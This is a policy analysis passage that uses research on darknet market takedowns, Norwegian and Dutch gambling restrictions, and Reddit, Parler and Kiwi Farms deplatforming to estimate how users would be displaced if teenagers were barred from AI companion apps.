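*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 market closures between 2013 and 2019. Total trade across the markets dropped after each closure and recovered in nine days on average (median three). Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the closed one.

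About 38% of the users in the data made only one transaction, and ElBahrawy and colleagues designed the measure behind the 85% to exclude such people. Each user in the data is also a set of linked Bitcoin addresses, so someone who started again with an unconnected wallet would appear to have quit.

Counting all trade in the data, the median user who moved had traded about ten times as much as the median user who did not. On the closed market, users who moved had traded an average of $2,725 each, compared with $476 for the others. If half of a market's users moved, these averages imply that they had accounted for 85% of its trade.

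Users who moved also tended to choose the same destination. In the first week, 66% of them on average went to a single market, and only 4% went to more than one. Excluding Russian-language sites, which few other users could read, the most common choice was the largest surviving market. Buyers have a reason to go where others go, since a market is useful to them only if sellers are there too.

Reputation also affects the choice. When the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed, its sellers rejected the official successor and moved to Archetyp, a German-run site. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* traced 83 of them and found that those with more daily sales tended to move earlier. Buyers could then follow the sellers they knew.

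The arrest of one large dealer shows what customers do when their usual source disappears without explanation. Dutch police arrested the man behind HollandOnline, one of Agora's leading MDMA sellers, in December 2014 but did not announce it until March, so his customers had no confirmed arrest to frighten them. Ladegaard compared the weekly revenue of the site's other established Dutch MDMA sellers before and after the arrest. Together they gained about $7,000 a week, 59% of the $11,800 HollandOnline had been making.

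That percentage could be too high or too low. Trade on the rest of Agora was growing at the time, so the rivals might have gained some of the money anyway. But the figure leaves out new sellers and dealers in other countries, who may have picked up more of HollandOnline's customers.

### Hansa, the market that police ran themselves

In 2017, police tried a new approach with Operation Bayonet. Dutch officers secretly took control of the Hansa market and ran it for 27 days. During that time, in early July, the FBI shut down AlphaBay, then the largest market, without saying it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users assumed its operators had run off, so they moved to Hansa, where the officers had turned off the encryption of private messages and were collecting buyers' addresses. On 20 July the officers closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

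*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examines the aftermath using records collected since 2014 from Dream Market, the main surviving site. Dream gained about 20 new users a day before July and more than 60 a day afterwards, with 180 on some days. Van Wegberg and Verburgh then looked up the 220 sellers who registered in July and August, using a search engine that matched usernames and encryption keys across markets. Sellers use these keys to sign messages and prove who they are.

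Half of the 220 sellers had come from AlphaBay, 8% had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% had sold on Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable history. Two thirds of the sellers with a history had kept both their name and their key, so their reputations moved with them. After the police announcement about Hansa, arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off, but the number of sellers without a history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many of these newcomers were established dealers who had given up their old identities because they feared the police had identified them.

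A seller who gives up an identity loses money, because the new one starts with no ratings or regular customers. Bhaskar and colleagues found that when 10% of a seller's customers left bad ratings in a month, sales were about 20% lower the next month.

The evidence on Hansa is weaker than the headline suggests because the market was small, having handled about a ninth as much money as AlphaBay by ElBahrawy and colleagues' totals. If Hansa's sellers had moved to Dream at the same rate as AlphaBay's, about 12 of the 220 would have come from Hansa alone, rather than about four. Some of the sellers without a history were probably real newcomers. The data also end about six weeks after Hansa closed.

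Ladegaard's counts of open markets fit the idea that Bayonet did more lasting damage. After Onymous the number fell from 19 to 12, but by May 2015 it had reached 22. After Bayonet it fell from 26 to 17 and was still 17 nearly eleven months later. These counts don't measure trade, though, and ElBahrawy and colleagues found that trade recovered after each closure, including those in Onymous and Bayonet. Running Hansa seems to have damaged sellers' reputations and made people slower to open new markets, without reducing drug sales for long.

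Darknet markets can lose users' trust without police action. In February 2024 the operator of Incognito Market blocked withdrawals while still accepting deposits, then threatened to publish users' transaction histories and private messages unless they paid. *Incognito Market*, by Arantes, Schilke and Rossman, describes how the operator exploited customers of a site that had built its reputation on security. According to Fares, in *An archetypal drug market*, sellers who had tried Incognito and other unstable sites never came to trust them, and many ended up on Archetyp.

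The police operation at Hansa was more unsettling for users than a scam or a takedown that only removes access, because any surviving market might also have been in police hands. Users cheated by an operator can look for a more honest one, and users who only lose access to a site are still free to trust the next one.

### Archetyp and the arrests that followed

Police closed Archetyp in June 2025, when it had more than 17,000 listings. They seized its servers in the Netherlands, froze €7.8 million and arrested eight people, including the suspected founder. Fares used forums and other open sources to track what users did next. Within hours, sellers reappeared on Dread, a discussion forum that the takedown had not affected, and posted signed messages to prove they were the same people. Many moved to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon.

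Moving was risky for users. Fake versions of Archetyp appeared within 48 hours, and fraudsters posing as known sellers offered refunds. The rush of users overloaded Abacus, which vanished within weeks, apparently in an exit scam. Fares gives no figures for how much trade recovered, so the case is more useful for understanding how users reorganise than for estimating how many do.

Police in 14 countries then went after the users, arresting 354 sellers and buyers in Operation TorNado between May 2025 and October 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). They targeted, among others, people who had used five markets that were already closed, including Archetyp (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*). Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users, so even if all 354 had used it, police would have arrested only about one user in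 1,700. It is too early to know whether the arrests have deterred anyone.

### Trade and harm

Takedowns can also push people towards more dangerous sources, such as street dealers. Diego Zambiasi compared American crime records from just before and just after large markets closed, and found that drug-related crime rose by between 5% and almost 10%, then returned to its earlier level within ten days. The online trade took about as long to recover in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, so some buyers or sellers may have temporarily moved to street dealing. Studies of darknet markets alone would miss this displacement.

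Drugs bought on the street may also be worse than drugs bought online. Bhaskar and colleagues compared bad ratings online with undercover purchases by American police. Buyers gave a negative rating to between 0.9% and 3.2% of online heroin sales, depending on the market, while 8.2% of the street purchases were rip-offs. For cocaine the figures were 1.4% to 3.8% online and 7.2% on the street. Most of the online complaints were about delivery or fraud, not quality. Customer ratings are a poor test of safety, because buyers may not notice that a drug is contaminated, or may die before they can leave a rating.

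Repeated closures could make the online markets more dangerous. Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store*, by a co-author of a study of Russia's Hydra market, argues that marketplaces free from the constant threat of closure have an incentive to regulate themselves and reduce risks to their customers. An operator who expects to be shut down next year has less reason to build a good reputation.

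The Dutch police took such differences into account while they ran Hansa. They banned the sale of fentanyl, an opioid that kills in tiny doses, but allowed other drugs because they reasoned that people would buy those elsewhere anyway. Ladegaard suggests that police could announce they will target the markets selling the most dangerous products first, so that users who move have a reason to prefer safer ones.

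None of these studies tracked drug users' health, so we don't know whether the closures prevented or caused overdoses. The studies also give no value of r that could apply to AI companions.

### How far companion users resemble drug buyers

Companion use would probably recover as quickly after a shutdown as the darknet drug trade did, because companion users can switch services even more easily than drug buyers can. A study that began a month after the shutdown could miss most of the switching.

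Companion bans may also move the heaviest users first, which would matter more than the speed. If half of a service's users move after a shutdown and half stop, and the movers had used it 5.7 times as much as the others, matching the ratio of average trade between the two groups on the closed darknet markets, then 85% of the hours move. If losing the service harms nobody and nothing harmful fills the hours of those who stop, the ban backfires once r is above about 1.2. Counting users instead of hours would put the threshold at 2.

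Onymous suggests that already having an account elsewhere helps predict who will move. Of the dealers who already had an account on a surviving market, 89% were still selling there after 12 weeks, compared with 8% of those who had to start afresh. The gap would be smaller for companion users, because the first group of dealers were probably more committed to begin with, and some dealers disappeared for fear of arrest, which companion users don't face. But a person who already has PolyBuzz or ChatGPT on their phone loses much less when Character.AI closes to them. Researchers could ask users which other apps they have before a restriction takes effect.

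Other parts of the comparison do not hold. People who buy drugs on the darknet have already decided to break the law and learned to use Tor and cryptocurrency, and many have lived through several market closures. Sellers depend on the trade for income. A 15-year-old on a mainstream companion app has none of this experience and may never have looked for an alternative. Casual users like this could quit at much higher rates than regular drug buyers do, although switching platforms is also far easier for them.

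After Onymous, sales fell for about nine weeks even on markets that police had left alone, probably because users worried about being caught. The companion restrictions described earlier put the legal duties on operators, so a teenager who moves to another app has little reason to fear punishment, and a ban on one service is unlikely to frighten people away from the rest.

Companion users could lose trust for other reasons, such as learning that a small site's developer was reading their chats. They might then leave for a service with a better reputation, as drug sellers left Incognito. If they came to distrust every operator, some might stop using companions, but others might turn to local models.

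## What gambling restrictions did to offshore play

When a government restricts gambling, players can often turn to offshore sites, which operate from abroad without a licence in the players' country and have little reason to follow its rules on deposits or problem gamblers. Governments would rather people use licensed sites, so regulators track channelisation, the share of the market that stays with licensed operators. After Norway removed its slot machines in 2007, gambling and calls for help both fell sharply, and offshore play grew only a little. In the Netherlands, more than nine in ten online players use licensed sites, but those sites take only a little over half of the money.

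### Counting players and counting money

Regulators can measure channelisation by players or by money. Counting players gives equal weight to someone who loses €5 a month and someone who loses €5,000. The money measure uses gross gaming revenue, which is stakes minus prizes, or the amount players lose.

The *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), a half-yearly report by the Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, estimates licensed sites' share of both players and money. In an average month of late 2025, about 480,000 people played only on licensed sites, 30,000 only on illegal ones and 20,000 on both. Licensed sites' share of players is 91% if people who use both are left out of the licensed group, and 95% if they are included. Their share of money is 53%.

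Together, the two measures show roughly how much each group loses. Both columns include the 20,000 people who use both kinds of site.

| Average month, July to December 2025 | Licensed sites | Illegal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Money lost by players | €100 million | €89 million |
| Average loss per player | €200 | €1,780 |

On these figures, a player on an illegal site loses about nine times as much as a player on a licensed one. On licensed sites, the 0.6% of accounts that lose more than €1,000 a month lose roughly €1,800 on average. If both estimates are right, the average customer of an illegal site resembles the heaviest losers on licensed sites.

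Both estimates are uncertain. The player numbers come from a panel run by the research company GfK, which tracks the devices of about 6,000 people. Only about 300 gamble online, so fewer than 30 use illegal sites, and the 91% could easily be off by three points in either direction. People who gamble illegally may also be less willing to install tracking software.

The Kansspelautoriteit estimates illegal revenue from the number of Google searches for illegal operators. During 2024 and 2025 this method made the illegal market appear to quadruple within a few months and then halve. Three operators accounted for the whole swing. The regulator suspected that someone had manipulated their search numbers, so it removed them from the calculation.

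Still, people on illegal sites probably lose much more. The two groups would have equal average losses only if the revenue estimate were nine times too high or the panel found only one illegal player in nine, and errors that large seem unlikely.

Licensed operators can use a high estimate of the illegal market's size to argue against taxes and limits, but this high estimate comes from the regulator, which used panel data it bought and search data from Google. A regulator has mixed motives, since a large illegal market justifies more enforcement but also suggests that its rules are driving players away.

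### The Dutch deposit limits of October 2024

The Netherlands licensed its first online operators in October 2021. Three years later it tightened its player protection rules, mainly by limiting net deposits (the money a player pays in minus the money they take out).

The average player on licensed Dutch sites lost €160 a month in the first half of 2024, €117 in the first half of 2025 and €124 in the second. The number of players with high losses dropped sharply, according to *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt*, a Dutch report on the gambling market. Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026) shows that licensed online revenue fell 18.5% in 2025 after growing 4.9% in 2024. Licensed online gambling in the EU as a whole grew 11% in 2025, according to the data company H2 Gambling Capital, so the Dutch fall was not part of an EU-wide decline.

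The gambling tax also rose, from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). Three licensed operators have announced that they will leave the Dutch market, citing the tax as one reason. A higher tax can also lead operators to offer worse odds or smaller bonuses, which might send players elsewhere even without deposit limits.

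Some players probably got round the limits without leaving the licensed market. The limits apply to each account separately, and the average player used 3.2 licensed sites in late 2025, up from 2.8 a year earlier. During 2025 the number of accounts active each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million while the number of players fell. The regulator thinks some people are opening extra accounts to avoid the limits. A time limit on one companion app would have the same weakness, since a teenager who reaches it can open another app.

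It is much harder to tell how much money moved to illegal sites. Licensed revenue fell by about €270 million in 2025, to €1.2 billion. If all of that money had moved, illegal revenue should have risen by about as much, but the regulator's estimates conflict on whether it rose. In spring 2026 the regulator reported steady growth in illegal revenue and estimated that licensed sites took 56% of all revenue in the first half of 2025 and 53% in the second. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator put the licensed share for the whole year at 59%, up from 54% in 2024.

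The share for a whole year cannot be higher than the share in each of its halves, so the regulator must have revised its estimates. Applied to licensed revenue, the October percentages imply that the illegal market shrank by a third, from about €1.26 billion to €840 million, in the first full year of the limits. The spring percentages imply illegal revenue of about €1 billion in 2025. Ministers told parliament that the general picture had not changed since the previous report, according to 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026). These estimates are too unstable to calculate m, the share of play that moved, from revenue.

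Surveys show little sign that severe problems became rarer. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 7,608 Dutch people in spring 2025 and estimated that 9% of online gamblers were at high risk of addiction, the same as a year earlier, while the share at moderate risk rose from 9% to 11%. Probably only a few hundred of those surveyed gambled online, so the survey could have missed a modest improvement. Also, if casual players quit, the high-risk share rises even when the number of high-risk players stays the same.

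The Dutch government sees the limits as a success. Ministers wrote to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that the changes had given players lasting protection and that the average player spent significantly less. But the protection they described applies to the regulated market, which has most of the players and perhaps only half of the losses. The regulator's *Toezichtagenda 2026* (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026) sets separate aims of keeping at least 90% of players with legal operators and reducing what illegal operators earn from Dutch players. The regulator was meeting the first aim in late 2025, but its estimates differ on whether it was making progress on the second.

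Illegal sites could do the most harm to people who have excluded themselves from gambling. The Dutch self-exclusion register, Cruks, held 111,534 names at the end of January 2026. Licensed online operators, casinos and slot-machine arcades must check the register and turn these people away. Illegal sites are among the few places where they can still gamble online, so those who relapse may end up playing without the register's safeguards.

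### Norway's slot machines

In 2001 more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in public places such as supermarkets and bus stations. As more people sought help for addiction, the government decided to give a state company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on the machines. While the operators fought the decision in court, the government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes, from July 2006. It removed them a year later. From 2009 Norsk Tipping introduced about a fifth as many new machines, which required a personal player card and capped each player's losses.

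*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys of 28,251 Norwegians from 2005 to 2018. The table gives its estimates of the share of people aged 15 or over who had taken part in each kind of gambling in the previous year.

| Kind of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
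| Slot machines and their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Slot-machine play fell by 17 percentage points between the first two periods, while play on foreign websites rose by less than one. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway as internet use grew.

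Counts of players could miss much of the movement, however, because about nine in ten people who played the machines also played other games. Someone who bought a lottery ticket every week and then put their slot-machine money into more tickets would not be counted as a new lottery player. Revenue figures include this extra spending. Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner on gambling in 2005, about 5.3 billion (45%) of it on slot machines. By 2008, with the machines gone, the total had fallen to 7.9 billion. Losses on other games had therefore grown by about 1.5 billion kroner, which would replace about 28% of the earlier slot-machine losses.

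If all of the growth came from former slot-machine money, m is 0.28 in the formula for a ban's net effect. If the rest of that gambling stopped, and stopping caused no harm and led to nothing harmful in its place, the break-even r, counted per krone lost, is about 3.5. But the revenue figures may leave out money that went to foreign operators. If another 20% of the slot-machine money went abroad unrecorded, the break-even r would fall to about 2.

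Gambling problems also seem to have become less common. Calls to the national helpline fell nearly 70%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, while revenue fell 33%. The larger drop in calls fits the machines' reputation as the form of gambling that caused the most trouble. Surveys using a nine-question test of gambling problems found 5.5% of Norwegians at moderate risk or worse in 2005 and 3.6% in 2008. The share rose to 4.4% in 2010, after the new machines arrived, and fell to 3.0% in 2013. These surveys used different methods, so small changes between them mean little.

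Ingeborg Rossow of the Norwegian Institute for Alcohol and Drug Research also urged caution in a 2014 conference presentation, *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*. She pointed out that people may have called the helpline less because it was no longer new, and that some gambling may have moved abroad without leaving a record. Norway also had no comparison group, and gambling participation fell in Sweden and Denmark over a similar period. The Norwegian Gaming Authority commissioned the surveys that Engebø and colleagues used and is one of the institutions behind their paper, so the regulator had a part in assessing its own policy. Participation in the surveys was also low, and in June 2010 only about 10% of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part.

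### What happened to the heaviest gamblers

The best evidence on displacement comes from surveys of the same people before and after slot machines were banned. Engebø and colleagues cite a panel of 1,293 adults who had played the machines and who, after the ban, gambled less often, had fewer gambling problems and were less likely to gamble at all. *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, a paper on gambling bans and crime, reports that the Norwegian researcher Lund found a fall in almost every form of gambling except on the internet. In another study that followed people over time, half of the frequent slot-machine players cut back or stopped.

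Other studies are less encouraging. *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits*, by the research institute SINTEF, compared surveys from before and after the ban and reported no significant change in gambling among people who had a gambling problem. Eli Torild Hellandsjø Bu and Arvid Skutle, of a treatment clinic in Bergen, interviewed 99 people with a gambling addiction. Most people seeking treatment before the ban had played slot machines, but only a third did afterwards, according to Science Norway. More of them bet on sports and gambled online after the ban.

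The clinic's results are what we would expect if some addicted players switched to other games, but they don't show how many did. People who recovered when the machines disappeared had no reason to seek treatment, so the researchers could interview only those who still had a problem. SINTEF's finding is harder to dismiss, but its survey of the general population included few people with gambling problems and could have missed a moderate improvement.

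The heaviest teenage players responded most to the banknote ban of 2006. The share of teenagers who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times, according to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of research on gambling restrictions. This is evidence that the heaviest young users of a restricted product do not always find a way around the restriction. But these teenagers were putting coins into machines in shops and had no smartphone that offered the same game from another company.

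According to Rossow, the banknote ban had no visible effect on problem gambling among adults, but removing the machines reduced it. Among teenagers, problems fell after the banknote ban, and the evidence on the removal is mixed. Adults with a serious habit may have been willing to carry coins, while a small inconvenience was enough to put off some teenagers.

### When part of the supply remains

Removing some of the machines did much less in South Australia. The state took out 2,168 gaming machines, but players could still move to another free one. In a survey of 400 gamblers, only 7.5% had changed their gambling as a result, and four fifths of that group, about 24 people, played less. Gambling revenue rose, according to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*.

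A brief total ban on gambling machines had clearer effects in South Dakota. During the three months the machines were off, treatment enquiries and the number of gamblers in treatment both fell quickly. Both rose again when the machines came back, but to a lower level than before. Three months is too short to show whether players would eventually have found a substitute.

These cases make up much of the evidence. According to the Nordic Welfare Centre, Rossow found only four measured examples of governments restricting gambling, compared with a larger literature on the effects of expanding it.

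### A supervised alternative

From 2009, Norway's new gambling machines gave players a legal option with built-in limits. Total gambling revenue, helpline calls and problem gambling among adults then rose, though none returned to its level before the ban. So the supervised machines did some harm, which has to be weighed against the offshore play they prevented, but nobody measured that play.

The state company, Norsk Tipping, took the same approach online in 2014, when foreign operators had almost all of the market for casino games. It launched its own casino, bingo and scratch games, which required players to set a personal loss limit and also imposed a maximum. Researchers questioned 5,809 Norwegians in 2013 and again in 2015. Of the few who had played online casino or bingo games in 2013, half had stopped by 2015, roughly a quarter used the Norwegian games, and roughly a quarter still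 played only elsewhere.

The share of Norwegians who gambled on foreign sites barely grew after 2014, even though the operators spent much more on television advertising aimed at Norway. But the share who played any online casino, bingo or scratch game rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, so the legal games seem to have attracted many new players as well as drawing some back from foreign sites. Online gambling was growing quickly across Europe at the time, and smartphones made it easier, so some of the new players would have started anyway. Problem gambling rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019, and helpline contacts rose by 12%.

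The same trade-off would apply to a companion app that a regulator approved for teenagers. It could draw some of them away from services with weak safeguards, but the approval could also encourage others to try a companion when they would never have looked for one.

### Blocking payments

Gambling sites need to take money from players and usually pay some of it back, so governments can order banks and payment firms to refuse transactions with unlicensed operators. Norway strengthened its ban on such payments in 2019. Engebø and colleagues think that restrictions on payments and marketing most likely helped to limit play on foreign websites, but they could not separate the effect of the restrictions from the effect of Norsk Tipping's new online games.

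Dutch authorities have also targeted the companies that illegal sites depend on. The regulator and public prosecutors explored whether they could use criminal law against payment firms that serve illegal sites (Mertens, 2026, *Ksa en OM onderzochten strafrechtelijke mogelijkheden tegen PSP's*). SIDN, which manages web addresses ending in .nl, scanned 100,000 sites and found 112 that offered illegal gambling. It made 1,800 gambling-related addresses unreachable (Op de Woerd, 2026, *Onderzoek SIDN legt duizenden .nl-domeinen rond illegaal gokken bloot*). An operator that loses a .nl address can still use one that SIDN does not manage.

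The regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, has called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator can beat a cross-border black market (Tupikova 2026, *KSA Chairman*). Neither the Norwegian nor the Dutch figures show how much offshore play a payment block alone prevents.

### How far gambling resembles companion use

The gap in the Dutch estimates between offshore sites' share of players and their share of money suggests how misleading a count of users could be for AI companions too. Suppose 10% of the teenagers who still use a companion after an age bar are on services without good safeguards, and they chat for nine times as long as the rest, which is about the ratio of losses per player in the Dutch estimates. That 10% would account for half of all the hours.

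Norway's result probably overstates how well a companion ban would work. The government could remove slot machines from every shop at once, and in 2007 the online substitutes were awkward to reach. The share of Norwegian gamblers who gambled online at least once a year later rose from 25.8% in 2013 to 58.3% in 2019. Companion users already have a phone with an app store, so more of them could switch to a substitute than Norwegian slot-machine players did. South Australia, where similar machines remained within easy reach, is a closer match for a ban that closes one app among many.

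Companion services are also less vulnerable to payment blocking than offshore casinos. An illegal casino cannot make money without taking deposits, whereas many companion apps are free to use and earn money from advertising or from the minority of users who subscribe.

Gambling harm is also easier to measure. A regulator can require licensed operators to hand over records of what each account lost, and can at least estimate the losses elsewhere. The harm of an hour with an AI companion has no similar unit. Gamblers also do not lose a relationship when a machine disappears, so the Norwegian figures contain no equivalent of L, the loss harm.

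## What deplatforming did to online communities

Deplatforming is the removal of a person, group or community from an online platform. Researchers can often trace what happens next because the people involved post in public and some keep the same username when they move.

Studies of deplatforming seem to disagree about whether it works, but many of them measure different things. Some cover only what people do on the platform that removed their community, while others count how many people move to a new platform or examine how they behave there. A ban can improve behavior on one site while a smaller, angrier version of the community continues on another.

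### What people did on the old platform

Much of the research concerns Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. In 2015 Reddit closed several for breaking its harassment rules, including FatPeopleHate, whose members mocked overweight people. In *You can't stay here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to test whether the ban reduced hateful behaviour or moved it to other parts of the site. More accounts than expected stopped posting, and those that stayed used far less hate speech, according to Vice's *study finds that banning trolls works to some degree*. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) note in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that FatPeopleHate's members tried to open more than 99 replacement subreddits, but Reddit quickly closed those too.

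In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits at once, an event known as the Great Ban. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) compares what about 16,500 regular members of 15 of the most popular ones wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison group of similar size from three large subreddits that stayed open. Of the affected members, 15.6% stopped posting on Reddit altogether, compared with about 2% of the comparison group.

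Software scored every comment for toxicity, meaning roughly how rude, hateful or threatening it was. The people who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed. Those who stayed became slightly less toxic, by 4.1% after the researchers adjusted for the trend in the comparison group. About 5% of them became more toxic, and their scores rose by more than 70% of the average score before the ban. However, most of these users did not post more or attract more attention.

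The affected members also wrote 32% fewer comments in the subreddits that stayed open, but the comparison group's comments fell by 28%, so the difference was small. If members had moved their old conversations to other parts of Reddit, their comments there should have fallen by less than the comparison group's.

People regroup more readily on the same platform when a similar forum is still open. In 2018 Reddit closed GreatAwakening, a subreddit for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Among the members Monti and colleagues could trace who stayed on Reddit, 70% then posted in The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. In the equivalent group from FatPeopleHate, only 6% posted in a subreddit on a similar topic.

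Facebook has tried removing a group's leaders while leaving its followers on the platform. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six such operations, each of which removed several hundred core members of a hate group. The researchers, who work for Facebook's owner, Meta, tracked 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the leaders' posts. Because the removals took place at different times, the researchers could compare affected audiences with those whose leaders Facebook had not yet removed. The removals cut the average number of hateful items people saw each day from 4.9 by nearly half an item, or about 10%.

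The quarter of the audience who had seen the most of the leaders' posts reacted differently at first, viewing and posting more hateful material. Within two months they too were viewing and posting less of it than they would have without the removals. In a three-week study, this backlash could have looked like the lasting result. The data cover only Facebook, so they cannot show whether these people also followed their leaders elsewhere.

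Removing some accounts can also make similar ones more prominent. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that after Twitter removed accounts, other right-wing influencers and commentators produced a larger share of the content, and commentators' tweets spread 88% more widely. The removals may not have caused all of this, since the pandemic was also changing what people talked about.

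### How many people moved

Many former members of FatPeopleHate and GreatAwakening went to Voat, a lightly moderated copy of Reddit that closed in 2020. Monti and colleagues estimated how many by counting the extra people who joined the matching Voat forums in the six months after each ban. They then matched usernames across the two sites to work out how many of the new arrivals had also stayed on Reddit.

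| What members did after the ban | FatPeopleHate (2015) | GreatAwakening (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Stayed on Reddit and also joined Voat | 15% | 41% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 10% |

About 19% of FatPeopleHate's members joined Voat, compared with 73% of GreatAwakening's. Monti and colleagues suggest that mocking strangers was a casual pastime for many people, while belief in a conspiracy became part of believers' identity. Changes in Voat may also explain some of the difference. It was tiny in 2015, when a rush of new users crashed its servers, but by 2018 it had grown and already had QAnon forums. The GreatAwakening estimate may also be too high, because it counts every extra newcomer as someone from Reddit, and some may have heard about QAnon from the news.

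Other communities built their own websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared two of them in the 120 days before and after they left Reddit. The_Donald moved in February 2020, when Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships, moved in November 2017 after Reddit closed it. In the table, new members are people posting for the first time, and their daily numbers come from trend lines the researchers fitted to the periods before and after each move.

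| | The_Donald on Reddit | The_Donald on its own site | Incels on Reddit | Incels on its own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| New members a day | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |

The number of people posting fell by about half in one community and by seven eighths in the other, but the number of posts barely changed over the four months. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the sharp drop in daily posts at the moment of the move, by 55% of the earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. Posting then grew again, and by the end of the period their trend lines for daily posts on both new sites were close to the level on Reddit just before the move.

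That recovery has other possible explanations. The protests over the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 increased activity on The_Donald's site, and excluding those weeks, its posting was not growing. Incels had been expanding quickly on Reddit, so it would probably have been much larger by then if Reddit had left it alone. Both communities lost members and newcomers, but whether their output fell depends on how long after the move one measures it.

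Voat also shows that talk about moving is a poor guide to movement, since people who have settled in discuss other things. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, measured activity in Voat forums for the 90 days before and after Reddit closed their counterparts. Posts and other interactions in the FatPeopleHate forum rose from 180 to 46,750, while the share that discussed moving between the two sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Activity in the GreatAwakening forum rose nearly tenfold, with no clear change in talk of moving.

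Ahmed also had someone read 609 of these messages to check the keyword searches that researchers often rely on. Only a fifth of the messages flagged by the strictest search were about moving, and the search missed 87% of the messages that were about moving. The study cannot show how many users came from Reddit, because it counts messages and does not match people across sites. The Reddit posts in which teenagers asked for alternatives to Character.AI have a similar weakness. Such posts could stop because the teenagers had given up or because they had switched to another app, such as PolyBuzz.

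### Parler and Kiwi Farms

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline on 11 January 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol. It returned on 25 February. In the meantime, similar platforms such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram stayed open.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans whose computers and phones carry tracking software. It matched 344 Parler users with 652 people who used other fringe platforms but hardly used Parler. Parler's shutdown lowered the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones, but raised the chance of a visit to another fringe platform by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The study detected no fall in use across all the platforms together.

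This study counts people who only read or watch, whom the Reddit studies miss because they don't post. Its result may differ from theirs partly for this reason. But it records only whether someone visited on a given day, so it can't show whether people spent less time on the new platforms. The six weeks also fell in an unusually tense period of American politics.

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people online and sometimes in person, survived its removal by finding ways around it. In August 2022 a member made a false report to Canadian police about a trans activist, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign on Twitter, and within two weeks Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, stopped protecting the forum. Several other internet companies followed.

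*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the forum Kiwi Farms until the end of 2022. The forum went offline for a week in September and another in October. Its members moved to its Telegram channels while it was down and returned when it came back. Its main rival gained no noticeable activity. The operator kept finding new hosts and eventually ran the site from his own company.

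By December the forum had about half its earlier posts and visits. Vu and colleagues report that 87% of casual members left while half of the core members stayed. These percentages overstate the effect because they count everyone who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, many of whom had presumably left years earlier. The fall in active users is a better measure, and the paper puts it at about 30% in one place and about half in another. Activity later returned to its old level for a time.

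The campaign also drew attention to the forum. Searches for its name rose sevenfold when Cloudflare acted, and nearly 1,500 people joined in the following months. Their posts were at first about twice as toxic as before, but within weeks the newcomers wrote much like everyone else.

### How people behaved after they moved

Monti and colleagues compared the messages of people who used the same name on Reddit and Voat. Most wrote less on Voat, though GreatAwakening members who had left Reddit completely wrote almost as much as before. The share of messages that the software classed as vulgar, offensive or violent rose from 21% to 30% for GreatAwakening and from 29% to 36% for FatPeopleHate, and stayed higher in both communities for up to two years.

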